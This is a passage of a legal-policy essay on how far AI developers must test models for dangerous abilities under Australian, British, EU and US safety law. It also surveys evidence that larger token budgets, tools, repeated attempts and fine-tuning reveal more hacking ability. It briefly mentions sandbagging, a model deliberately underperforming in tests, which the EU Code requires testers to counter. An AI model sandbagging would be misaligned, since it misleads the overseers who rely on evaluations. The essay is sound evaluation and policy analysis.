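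The legislation marks the boundary between these stages only with the words "necessary" and "sufficient". Engineers can usually agree on where that boundary falls for a machine guard. An AI developer would find it much harder to show that its assessment was sufficient if its model still scored higher with every increase in the token budget.

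## What ought a developer to know under Australian safety law?

Australian safety law uses the same phrase as the British Act, but Australian parliaments have also defined it. Section 18 of the model Work Health and Safety Act lists what a court must weigh, including what the duty holder "knows, or ought reasonably to know" about a risk and the ways of controlling it. A developer that tested badly therefore can't rely on its ignorance if a reasonable developer would have known more.

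Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, maintains the model Act as a template. The model Act has legal force only where a parliament enacts it. The Commonwealth and every state and territory except Victoria have done so, with local changes. Victoria has its own Act with a similar definition.

### Five factors, with cost last

Under section 18, "reasonably practicable" means whatever a person could reasonably do, at the time in question, to keep people healthy and safe. A court weighs everything relevant, including:

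1. how likely the hazard or risk is to occur
2. how much harm it might cause
3. what the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the hazard or risk and about ways of eliminating or minimising it
4. whether those ways are available and suitable
5. what they would cost, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The fifth factor, cost, applies only "after assessing the extent of the risk" and the available ways of dealing with it. According to Safe Work Australia's *The meaning of ‘reasonably practicable’*, a guideline on section 18, this order reflects a clear presumption in favour of safety ahead of cost. Under the guideline, cost is unlikely ever to justify leaving out a suitable precaution if death or serious injury is at least moderately likely. A firm that can't afford a precaution the law requires should not carry on the activity.

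Gross disproportion is less prominent in Australian safety law than in *Edwards*, where it decides the case. In section 18 it is part of the last of five factors, and Victoria's list includes cost but not gross disproportion.

The larger difference concerns knowledge. Asquith told the mine owner to compare the risk with the sacrifice before any accident, but not how much the owner had to find out first. Section 18 addresses this in its third factor, which covers both what a person knows and what they ought reasonably to know. Lawyers call the second part constructive knowledge, because the law treats people as if they had it. If a manufacturer writes to a warehouse owner to say that a forklift's brakes are faulty, an owner who never opens the letter is in much the same position as one who reads it and does nothing.

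Constructive knowledge, meaning what a firm ought to know, counts in addition to what the firm actually knows. A developer that knew more than the rest of its industry would therefore have to act on that knowledge, as Courtaulds should have done in *Baker*.

### Where the knowledge is supposed to come from

Safe Work Australia asks what a reasonable person in the duty holder's position, such as someone in the same industry, would be expected to know. It calls this the state of knowledge. A firm can acquire this knowledge by consulting its workers and others in the industry, assessing risks and analysing earlier incidents. It can also read regulations, codes of practice, regulators' advice, reputable technical standards, industry publications and scientific literature.

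For an AI developer, the equivalents would include papers on elicitation, rivals' safety reports, published accounts of misuse and advice from outside specialists in biology or computer security. There is less official guidance. Safe Work Australia published guidance in 2026 on AI at work, and FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* reported the agency's warning that introducing or changing such technology may create new safety risks or alter existing ones. An employer would now struggle to claim that it did not know AI could affect safety, but the warning is too general to be much help to a developer deciding how to test a model for hacking ability.

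Under the guideline, firms should also look for hazards before an activity starts, and consider human misuse and how hazards might combine. The guideline describes this search as itself reasonably practicable. That goes further than section 18, which lists knowledge as a factor to weigh but does not separately require firms to seek it. The guideline isn't binding, but a court would probably find this part persuasive, because a firm that never looks for hazards will rarely know what it ought to know about them.

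The Longford explosion is a good example of a firm lacking knowledge it could have obtained. On 25 September 1998 a heat exchanger at Esso's gas plant in Victoria became so cold that its steel turned brittle. It broke when workers tried to warm it up, and the explosion and fire killed two of them. A royal commission found that Esso had never carried out a HAZOP, a standard study in which engineers work through what could go wrong in each part of a plant, on the gas plant where the accident happened. Esso had planned one and had already studied two newer gas plants on the same site, so it could hardly say that the method was obscure or impractical. In 2001 a jury convicted Esso of safety offences and the Supreme Court of Victoria fined it A$2 million. The convictions covered several failures, including in training, so they don't establish how much a firm must spend on looking for hazards.

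### A designer's power to check

The leading Australian case on a designer's duty arose from an accident in 1993. Zdenko Slivak was levering a one-tonne steel plate into position about 15 metres up an air-filtering tower when the plate fell, taking him with it and breaking both his legs. His employer had built the supporting frame out of square and the plate slightly too small. If both had been within the designer's tolerances, the plate would have stayed up, though in the worst permitted case it would have overlapped its support by only a millimetre on one side. An engineer testified that extra diagonal supports, costing about A$2,000 for the whole tower, would have prevented the fall.

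In *Slivak v Lurgi (Australia) Pty Ltd* (2001), a High Court of Australia case, Slivak sued the designer of a structure, Lurgi, and lost. Three of the judges held that the designer had to make the structure safe to build as designed. The duty covered matters "within the power of the designer to perform or check", such as the loads the structure would bear during construction. It did not cover a builder's departures from the drawings, partly because the South Australian Act gave the builder a separate duty.

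A developer clearly has the power to test its own model with a published prompting method before release. A customer who later retrains the model is more like Slivak's employer. That comparison is weaker if no law gives the customer a duty of its own, because the judges relied on how the Act divided responsibility.

Justice Gaudron would have sent the case back to the lower court because she thought it had missed that the statutory duty was stricter than ordinary reasonable care. She cited *Edwards*, among other cases, for the rule that a court judges what was reasonably practicable by what was known at the relevant time. She agreed that Slivak had to prove his case, but added that a plaintiff may need to show very little before the defendant has to produce evidence. Proof of a simple, cheap and effective precaution might be enough. Her remarks didn't decide the appeal, but they are a fairly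 good guide to how a court might react to a developer that had ignored a cheap test.

### A possible precaution is not always a required one

*Slivak* was a civil claim. In a prosecution, the Australian rule is much more favourable to the firm than section 40 of the British Act, as the High Court of Australia's decision in *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v The Queen* (2012) shows.

Baiada hired one contractor to catch chickens at a Victorian farm and another to truck them to its plant. During loading one night in 2005, a chicken catcher without a forklift licence was moving a stack of crates with a forklift when another stack fell and killed Mario Azzopardi, who ran the trucking firm. At its trial, Baiada called no witnesses and argued that it could leave the loading to experienced contractors, but the jury convicted it.

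A majority of the Victorian Court of Appeal thought that Baiada could easily have given the contractors safety instructions and checked that they followed them. The necessary precautions were common sense and known throughout the industry, and issuing instructions would have cost very little. The High Court nevertheless quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had not properly told the jury what the prosecution had to prove. The prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that hiring the contractors was not enough. Showing that Baiada could have taken another step that might have helped did not prove this. The High Court also noted that the majority below had not considered how Baiada would have checked on the contractors, what this would have cost, or how likely the accident was.

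In an Australian case about AI testing, a prosecutor might prove that a better elicitation method existed and that every serious developer knew about it, and still lose for lack of evidence about what running it would have involved. Saying nothing might therefore work for a developer in Australia, though it would usually be a bad strategy in Britain, where the developer would have to prove that further testing was not reasonably practicable.

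### Duties on those who make and supply products

Sections 22 to 25 of the model Act apply to people who design, manufacture, import or supply "plant", substances or structures for use at work. Each must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the product is without risks to health and safety. Designers and manufacturers must also carry out or arrange "any calculations, analysis, testing or examination that may be necessary" to perform that duty. Importers and suppliers can do the tests or make sure someone else has done them. Section 26 covers people who install, construct or commission plant and structures, and has no separate testing clause.

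The testing clause works much like section 6 of the British Act, because it has no cost limit of its own but supports a duty that has one. The older South Australian Act considered in *Slivak* required only tests that were "reasonably necessary", so the model Act looks slightly stricter. The model Act has no equivalent of Britain's separate duty to do research.

Australian safety law requires those in the supply chain to pass on adequate information about the results of their tests. If this applied to AI, a developer that found its model was good at hacking would have to tell the companies it supplied, so that they could decide what precautions to take. Those companies would also need to know how the developer had tested the model, including the token budget and tools it gave the model.

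However, these sections fit dangerous-capability testing poorly. Plant includes machinery, equipment, tools and their components, which might cover a model built into a warehouse robot. Whether it covers a chatbot on a website is much more doubtful. The sections also mainly protect people who use the product at work for its intended purpose, or who are nearby when others do. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital isn't using it for its intended purpose.

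Section 19(2) requires a business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its work doesn't put other people's health and safety at risk. Releasing a model might count as part of that work, but no Australian court appears to have decided whether it does.

### The New South Wales law on digital work systems

New South Wales has passed a safety law that explicitly covers AI. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws* describes the state as the first in Australia to regulate AI-related workplace risks specifically. The Act defines a "digital work system" as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform, which is broad enough to include both a rostering program and an advanced model.

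The new section 19(3)(c1) makes clear that a business's existing duty to its workers includes protecting them from risks arising from its use of digital work systems. Before the upper house considered the NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill's section 21A required a business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that software allocating work didn't put workers at risk. The business also had to consider whether the allocation led to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination.

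The duty to "consider" these four risks did not mention reasonable practicability. A delivery company could reject a remedy because of its cost, but it had to consider whether its app was giving drivers impossible schedules. This is a duty to look for risks, but a modest one, because a company might consider a risk without doing any testing.

Most of the law had not started by mid-2026. According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, the Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but only provisions connected with preparing guidelines took effect. The guidelines concern a new power for union officials who suspect a breach of safety law to require a business to help them inspect a digital work system. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* says everything else will begin on a date the government announces,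 at least a month after the guidelines are published. The law firm Holding Redlich, however, thinks the core duties need not wait for the guidelines. Either way, the government has to set a date, and it is unclear whether it has done so since mid-2026.

More changes may follow. The ACTU welcomed a safety review that would give workers new protections from AI (*Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks*, October 2026). The New South Wales minister must review the state's provisions if the national model laws come to cover substantially the same subject.

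Even once fully in force, this law will do little to settle how thoroughly a developer must test for dangerous abilities, because it protects workers from the systems their own business uses. An AI company would owe the duty to its own staff, but the hospital's patients would still have to rely on section 19(2).

### A developer that used only simple prompts

Suppose an Australian developer gives a new model 50 hacking exercises, asks for each solution once in plain words, and finds nothing worrying. Eight months earlier, researchers had published a method, with working code, that gives models hacking tools and repeated attempts. Testing the model this way would have cost A$20,000 and shown that it could break into hospital networks. The developer releases the model without special safeguards, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. Assume a court accepts that section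 19(2) covers the release.

The court would first consider how likely the harm was, judged at the time of release. That depended on what the model could do. The developer would point to tests that had shown almost no danger, but those tests are good evidence only if they were adequate. The court therefore can't settle the first factor without considering the third, which is what the developer knew or ought reasonably to have known about the risk.

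The degree of harm is easier to assess. The developer didn't need to test anything to know that patients can die when a hospital loses its computers.

The court would have to decide in two steps what the developer ought to have known. The developer ought to have known about the method, because it had been in the industry's literature for eight months and anyone could download the code. However, nobody had used the method on this model, so reading the literature would not have revealed the result. The developer ought to have known about the dangerous ability only if a reasonable developer would have run the test. A reasonable developer surely would have, because the test would have cost only A$20,000 and the model could endanger patients.

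The fourth factor is whether suitable ways of reducing the risk were available. Safe Work Australia considers a precaution suitable if it is effective and practical and doesn't introduce new and higher risks. A capability test alone would not have protected anybody, so the prosecutor would have to identify what the developer could have done with the result, such as checking who its users were, blocking requests to attack networks or delaying the release, and show that this would probably have reduced the risk.

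Cost is considered last, and includes the safeguards as well as the test. If the test costs A$20,000 and the safeguards cost A$500,000, the total is A$520,000. It would be hard to call that grossly disproportionate to a serious risk of attacks on hospitals. The developer has probably broken its duty, if the prosecutor presents the evidence on likelihood and cost that was missing in *Baiada*.

### If the method were secret or expensive

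Suppose that the method was unpublished and known only to a small group of criminals. The developer could not reasonably have known about it, unless its own staff had discovered it or it had ignored an obvious expert who could have explained it. But this would not excuse relying on simple prompts, because the developer should still have known that plain questions understate what models can do. Researchers had published that finding many times. If the developer had tried the published methods and found nothing, it would have a good defence. If it had tried none of them, its defence would depend on whether any would have revealed the ability, or at least enough warning signs to justify safeguards.

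Suppose instead that the method was public but cost A$20 million to run. The developer would then know that its tests had left an important question open, and why. The expense might excuse it from running the full method, but it could have run part of it for much less, or assumed that the model had the ability and added the A$500,000 safeguards without further testing. Safe Work Australia says that when one precaution costs too much, the firm must still consider cheaper ones, so a developer that did nothing because the best test was expensive would be in a weak position.

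### Can cost excuse ignorance?

The wording of section 18 supports two answers. On a literal reading, the gross disproportion test does not apply to the cost of finding out about a risk, because the fifth factor covers the cost of "eliminating or minimising the risk" and a capability test does neither by itself. The cost of testing then matters only through the word "reasonably" in "ought reasonably to know". That could help a developer, because raising a doubt about whether a reasonable firm would have paid for the test is easier than arguing gross disproportion.

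However, the fifth factor also requires the firm to assess the extent of the risk before it considers cost. A developer that has made no serious assessment therefore can't yet rely on cost. The guideline supports this, since it calls for firms to identify hazards in advance and includes risk assessment among the ordinary sources of knowledge.

As in Britain, cost probably doesn't excuse a developer from the first round of testing, but it may limit how much later testing is required. Once a developer has applied the methods known in its industry, it could argue under the words "ought reasonably to know" that a reasonable developer would not have spent another A$20 million on more testing.

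### When nobody knows the answer

A developer doesn't have constructive knowledge of an ability if no known method would have revealed it and nobody had reason to suspect it, even if someone discovers a method a year later.

Most of the sources that Safe Work Australia lists depend on someone having encountered the hazard before. A factory buying an ordinary metal press can read about accidents on similar presses. But before an AI model is released, only its developer and perhaps a few invited testers have used it. The literature can therefore describe good methods and how earlier models behaved, but not what the new model can do. If the developer doesn't test the model, there may be nobody else who could know its hazards.

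The difficult case is an ability that experts suspect a model has but can't confirm or rule out. The developer then knows, or ought to know, about both the possible hazard and its own uncertainty. Section 18 allows a court to consider both, along with any precautions that would work whether or not the ability is real. But it doesn't specify what likelihood to assign to a danger nobody has been able to measure.

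## Does any current law set this limit for AI testing?

No law in Britain, the European Union or the United States yet sets the point at which an AI developer may stop testing a model for dangerous abilities. Britain's safety law includes an express cost limit, but that law may not apply to AI models at all. EU law requires developers to test the most capable models but doesn't mention cost. California and New York mostly require developers to publish and follow their own safety plans.

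### Is a model an "article for use at work"?

The duties to test and do research in section 6 of the 1974 Act apply to an "article for use at work". Section 53 defines this as plant designed for people to use or operate at work, or a component of such plant. "Plant" includes machinery, equipment and appliances. A warehouse robot qualifies, and the model that steers it is arguably a component. A chatbot on a website is a much harder case because Parliament wrote section 6 for things that people set, clean and maintain, though an office worker might call the chatbot equipment.

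Courts have had similar trouble classifying software in other areas of law. In Computer Associates v The Software Incubator, a dispute over a sales agent's compensation, the Court of Appeal held in 2018 that downloaded software was not "goods". The European Court of Justice held in 2021 that it was. Neither court was considering safety law, so a judge applying the 1974 Act could decide either way. A model that never leaves the developer's servers is even less like an ordinary article than a downloaded program.

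If a court accepted that a model was an article, section 6(1) would protect people mainly while someone at work was using it. That might cover an electrician who follows a model's dangerous wiring advice, but it is less likely to cover a terrorist at home who wants help with a pathogen. The research duty in section 6(2) is wider, because it covers any risk to health or safety that the design or article may create. A prosecution over a lack of elicitation would probably be stronger under section 6(2).

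### How far does the duty to the public reach?

Section 3 protects the public from risks that an employer's business creates, so the question of what counts as an article doesn't arise. Releasing a model is plausibly part of an AI company's business. The duty doesn't cover purely financial harm, so it wouldn't apply to a model that helped thieves empty bank accounts, though it might apply to one that helped them shut down a hospital.

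The developer would argue that the criminal created the risk. That argument is incomplete, because HSE expects employers to protect shop and hospital staff from violent customers and patients, who also act deliberately. But those employers control the place where the violence happens. Holding a developer responsible for what a stranger does with its model in a place it doesn't control would extend the duty a long way, and no British court appears to have done it.

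Another obstacle is that the Act generally applies to work activities in Great Britain, and most of the leading developers train and test their models in the United States. A company that did all its testing in California would say that it ran that part of its business abroad. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would find this harder to argue.

HSE's published approach to AI is mostly about employers that use it. HSE expects them to assess any use of AI that affects health and safety, and to reduce the risks, including those from cyber attacks, so far as is reasonably practicable. If a port uses AI to control its cranes, for example, HSE will expect the port to have assessed what happens when the software makes a mistake. The published approach gives little reason to think that an inspector would investigate how a developer tested a general-purpose model for help with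 biological weapons.

A new Act could settle whether this limit applies to AI testing. In July 2024 the government promised legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but no such duty is in force, and AISI still tests models by agreement with the companies. In March 2025 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a private member's bill under which businesses should test AI thoroughly and regulators should consider whether the cost of a burden was proportionate to the risk. This ordinary proportionality test would be easier on developers than the gross disproportion test in *Edwards*.

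### The European duty to evaluate models

The EU's AI Act requires developers, wherever they are based, to test "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" that they place on the European market. The law presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The article doesn't mention cost or reasonable practicability.

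The EU AI Act doesn't name any protocols. The detail is in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted under chairs including Yoshua Bengio. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. But a developer that doesn't sign it, such as Meta, has to show the European Commission another adequate way of complying.

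The Code's signatories promise "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must use techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in a test. The Code's examples include prompting, tools, scaffolds, further training and more computing time. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and give it the tools it is likely to have in ordinary use. The basic set-up used when GPT-4o solved 26 hacking exercises would almost certainly have failed this standard, because an amateur could have installed the missing tools.

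The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. An AI developer that has signed the Code must therefore keep up with the latest elicitation methods. British nuclear inspectors accept "good practice" as sufficient, so a nuclear firm can usually rely on an established standard.

A developer that hasn't signed could argue for a less demanding reading of the same words. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, quote a draft Commission request for technical standards on AI, which defined the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability based on consolidated findings, not necessarily including research that was still experimental. Under that definition, a scaffold published last month might not count yet.

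### Where the Code lets a developer stop

The closest thing to a stopping rule in the Code of Practice depends on test results. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, allow a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A developer might meet this condition if its model can't solve simple hacking exercises even with good tools and many attempts, but would not if the model's score is still rising, however much the developer has already spent.

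The Code also lets a company do without outside evaluators when a new model is no more capable than one that has already been through the full process, such as when it releases a smaller, cheaper version of that model. The new model must score no higher on up-to-date benchmarks, and the company must be able to foresee no materially different danger. The weakness is that benchmark scores depend on elicitation, which the Code partly allows for by requiring a safety margin for measurement errors.

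The Code also describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks and methods, and calls for enough computing power for long runs and repeats. The 20-day figure is a guide to the minimum a testing team needs, and doesn't entitle a developer to stop testing once that time has passed.

Twenty days may also be too short to match a serious adversary. For the separate purpose of protecting models from theft, the Code describes attackers equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If the same group spent three months trying to misuse a model, they would put in about 600 working days in total. Testers would need a team of 30 to do as much in 20 days. Real attackers would spend only part of their time on elicitation, so 30 is probably too many, but a team of three could hardly match them.

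A developer that stops testing while doubts remain may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable with a safety margin, which must allow for the possibility that the tests didn't bring out the model's full abilities. It must also tell the EU's AI Office how it elicited those abilities, and reassess the risk if better evaluation methods or a larger computing budget undermine its conclusions. A developer can therefore spend less on testing if it assumes the model is more dangerous than the tests showed and adds safeguards to match.

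### Could a European developer still plead cost?

Article 56 calls for codes of practice whose measures are "proportionate to the risks", and the Code repeats the principle. Read literally, this wording ties the amount of scrutiny to the size of the risk, not to the developer's costs. But EU law also has a general principle of proportionality, under which a burden should be no heavier than its aim requires. A developer could argue that another €20 million of testing that is unlikely to change any decision would breach that principle.

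The argument has merit but also some difficulties. The Code's signatories acknowledge that assessing these risks deserves significant time and resources, and that precaution matters most where scientific evidence is incomplete. The Code makes some allowance for small and medium-sized companies, which ONR would not do for a small nuclear firm. However, the allowance mainly concerns reporting and support, and doesn't lower the standard of elicitation.

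The cost of a test might matter more at the penalty stage. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if the breach was intentional or negligent. It must consider proportionality when it sets the fine. A developer that left out an extremely expensive test might therefore argue that it was not negligent, or at least that it deserved a smaller fine.

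### The argument over "as far as possible"

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applications or helps run a power grid. The Commission's 2021 draft would have required providers of these systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that this requirement was unworkable, because a provider can always add one more precaution, and suggested ALARP as a possible compromise.

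Their best evidence came from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP. The standards body then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce risks without considering economics. The organisations that certify devices reported that firms no longer knew when to stop reducing risks. Some consultants told their clients to keep considering costs, but in a separate document.

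These are only a handful of reactions from one industry, but they are what one would expect. A company with a limited budget will weigh costs whatever the law requires, and a regulator can't check a calculation that the company keeps hidden. Under ALARP, the company has to defend its calculation openly. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also liked that gross disproportion favours precaution, which they thought suited AI because some AI risks are very unlikely but very grave.

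Fraser and Bello y Villarino took seriously the main objection to a cost limit, which is that it asks engineers to make value judgements about other people's safety and rights when their employer saves money if they judge the risk to be small. "As far as possible" at least makes clear that cost is no excuse. They replied that a standard that ignores cost still requires these judgements, because somebody has to decide what the state of the art requires. In practice, that might be a standards committee or the largest technology companies. They wanted regulators to give guidance and affected people to have a say.

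The final Act replaced "as far as possible" with "in as far as technically feasible", rather than with ALARP. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks to that extent through design and development. On its own, the new phrase is about as strict as the old one, because a precaution can be technically feasible and still ruinously expensive. But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by providing adequate technical information. It also calls for an appropriate balance in carrying out the requirements, and for a remaining risk that is "judged to be acceptable". A provider could use any of these phrases to argue for a cost limit.

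Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads Article 9 as requiring providers to reduce risk until doing more would be grossly disproportionate. This reading is possible, but Article 9 does not contain the words "grossly disproportionate", and the Commission's earlier hostility to ALARP also counts against it.

Article 9 is clearer about the purpose of testing, which is to find the most suitable precautions for a high-risk system. Providers must test against metrics and probability thresholds they have set beforehand. This makes it harder to stop as soon as the results look good, although the provider still chooses the threshold. No court will rule on any of this soon, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

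### American laws and the developer's own plan

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it assesses whether a model has reached them, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also follow that framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

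SB 53 doesn't set a level of elicitation. A company that commits to 2 million tokens per task in its framework can comply by using 2 million, even if 50 million would have revealed a dangerous ability. If it commits to 50 million and stops at 20 million to save money, it has broken the law, and the expense of the rest is no defense. A company may later weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. These rules give developers a reason to promise little, and their frameworks were not demanding to begin with.

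The law does have one check on weak testing. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. If a company tested its model only with plain questions and then announced that the model couldn't help hackers, a court might well find that statement unreasonable. The company could avoid the problem by describing its tests accurately and claiming less.

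New York nearly set an independent standard. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court applying those words would probably have considered what further testing would cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's. The amended Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's, relies on the developer's own framework.

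The federal government has no comparable testing statute, but ordinary negligence law still applies, and it takes cost into account. In United States v Carroll Towing, a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. If a test cost $1 million and would avert $600,000 of expected harm, a developer could skip it under Hand's formula. With a disproportion factor of 3, as in the British oil platform example, the developer would have to run it. As Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out, judges rarely calculate this precisely. They mainly look for an obvious imbalance.

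### Which regimes have a cost limit?

| Regime | Who must test | How thoroughly | Cost limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain's 1974 Act | Developers, if the Act reaches them | As far as the safety duties require | Express, at least after a sufficient first assessment |
| Australia's model Act | Developers, if the Act reaches them | As a reasonable developer would | Express for precautions, arguable for testing |
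| EU Article 55 and the Code | Developers of the most capable models | At the state of the art, and at least as well as likely misusers | Could be read in through proportionality |
| EU rules for high-risk systems (postponed) | Providers of those systems | Against thresholds set beforehand | Could be read in through "reasonably" |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | As their own frameworks promise | None |
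| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers | As their own frameworks promise | None |

A cost limit is hardly necessary under the American regimes, because a developer that finds testing too expensive can commit to less of it. A court in Britain or Australia would consider gross disproportion only after a prosecutor had persuaded it that workplace safety law covers the release of an AI model.

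The first serious dispute about the cost of elicitation is therefore most likely to arise in the EU, where developers owe a demanding duty and the Commission can now enforce it. If the Court of Justice allowed a cost defence based on ordinary proportionality, developers could probably stop testing sooner than they could under *Edwards*. If it gave more weight to precaution, the test might be close to gross disproportion.

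## How much more does extra elicitation effort reveal?

A court deciding whether a developer could refuse another round of elicitation would need to know what the round would have cost and what it would probably have revealed. Both can be estimated fairly well for hacking tests, where extra computing time costs little and usually reveals more ability, and scores are often still rising when testers stop. Estimates for biology are poor because the most realistic test is a laboratory trial that costs nearly $2 million and may still be inconclusive.

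### Better prompts and tools

The estimate that better prompts and tools can be worth five to twenty times more training compute dates from 2023. Later work has asked how far compute used to run a model can replace compute used to train it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much compute when the model runs. It also finds that the gains from longer runs eventually level off.

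Much of the benefit of better prompts and tools seems to come from fixing a bad set-up. Turtayev and colleagues made large gains with GPT-4o, mostly by removing mundane obstacles, whereas METR started from a decent set-up and gained almost nothing.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. It normally uses two general-purpose scaffolds. In February, METR (2026) tested sceptics' suspicion that models would do much better in Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It found no significant difference from its usual results for either Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code or GPT-5 in Codex. When it resampled the data to allow for chance, Claude Code beat the usual scaffold in 50.7% of samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude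 Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed Opus 4.5's time horizon.

People mostly use these tools interactively, checking the work as it goes, whereas no human intervened during METR's tests. A criminal who used the tools interactively might therefore get more out of them than METR did.

### More attempts

McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in a single run. The average gain from the first submission to the best result ranged from 6 percentage points on difficult mathematics problems to 17 on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. Three submissions were enough for 90% of the gain on the mathematics and medical questions, but the expert questions took 12 or 13.

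The researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, which overstates how useful the model is to someone who can't tell the right answer from the wrong ones. On the expert questions, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model got automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when it didn't.

A hacker can often tell whether an attempt worked without extra checking, because the attack either gets into the system or doesn't. Someone following a laboratory procedure may wait days to discover that a step has failed. Allowing many attempts is therefore realistic in a hacking test, but it could exaggerate how useful a model would be to a novice in a laboratory.

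### More computing time

The best evidence concerns computing time, and much of it comes from AISI. AISI reported in March 2026 that when it and the security company Irregular raised token budgets on their private hacking tests, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. AISI later found the same effect when it measured hacking tasks by how long they would take a person. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks of about 2 hours. With 50 million, AISI estimated that this rose to about 14 hours.

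AISI also uses a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, also from AISI, compared seven models on a 32-step corporate attack and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, and found no plateau in performance as compute increased. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, the oldest seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest had levelled off at a high score.

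This kind of test is not expensive. McFadyen and colleagues' suite of 71 hacking exercises, with five attempts at each, required 355 runs per model. That would cost about $3,600 at AISI's average of $10 a run, or $21,300 at $60 a run. A company that trains frontier models could hardly call either sum grossly disproportionate to a serious risk.

Doubling the testing budget five more times could raise the cost from $3,600 to about $114,000, and doubling it ten more times could raise it to $3.6 million, though the last doubling would bring no larger gain than the first.

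Outside hacking, the returns vary much more. McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the budgets testers typically use with scores at much larger ones:

| Type of task | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) | Still rising at the larger budget? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some models |
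| Command-line work (TerminalBench) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six models |
| Mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer models |
| Expert questions (*Humanity's Last Exam*) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two models |
| Medical questions (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The budget for command-line work rose by only about a third, which makes the gain look negligible. If each task kept improving at its current rate, a tenfold budget increase would add about 9 points on command-line work and about 1 on software repair. A developer that looked only at the size of the last gain, and not at how much the budget had grown, could easily conclude too early that performance had levelled off.

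*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast within computer security. Models succeeded more often on a set of hacking exercises as spending increased, but extra spending didn't meaningfully improve their results on exercises where they investigated attacks as defenders. A tester therefore can't assume that the gains from extra spending on one kind of security work will be the same on another.

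Some tasks need far larger budgets. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test developed with METR, models must rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. One run on another program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Many coding tests stop at $1 to $10 per task, and a $10 limit would have missed the toolkit result. Epoch AI couldn't rule out that memorised code helped.

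### Further training

A tester can also fine-tune a model, which means training it on the kind of task being tested. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) fine-tuned two small, openly published Qwen3 models on synthetic records of hacking exercises. On one hacking benchmark, the larger model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 2.0% to 7.7%. Allowing a second attempt added only 1 percentage point before the training and about 2 after it.

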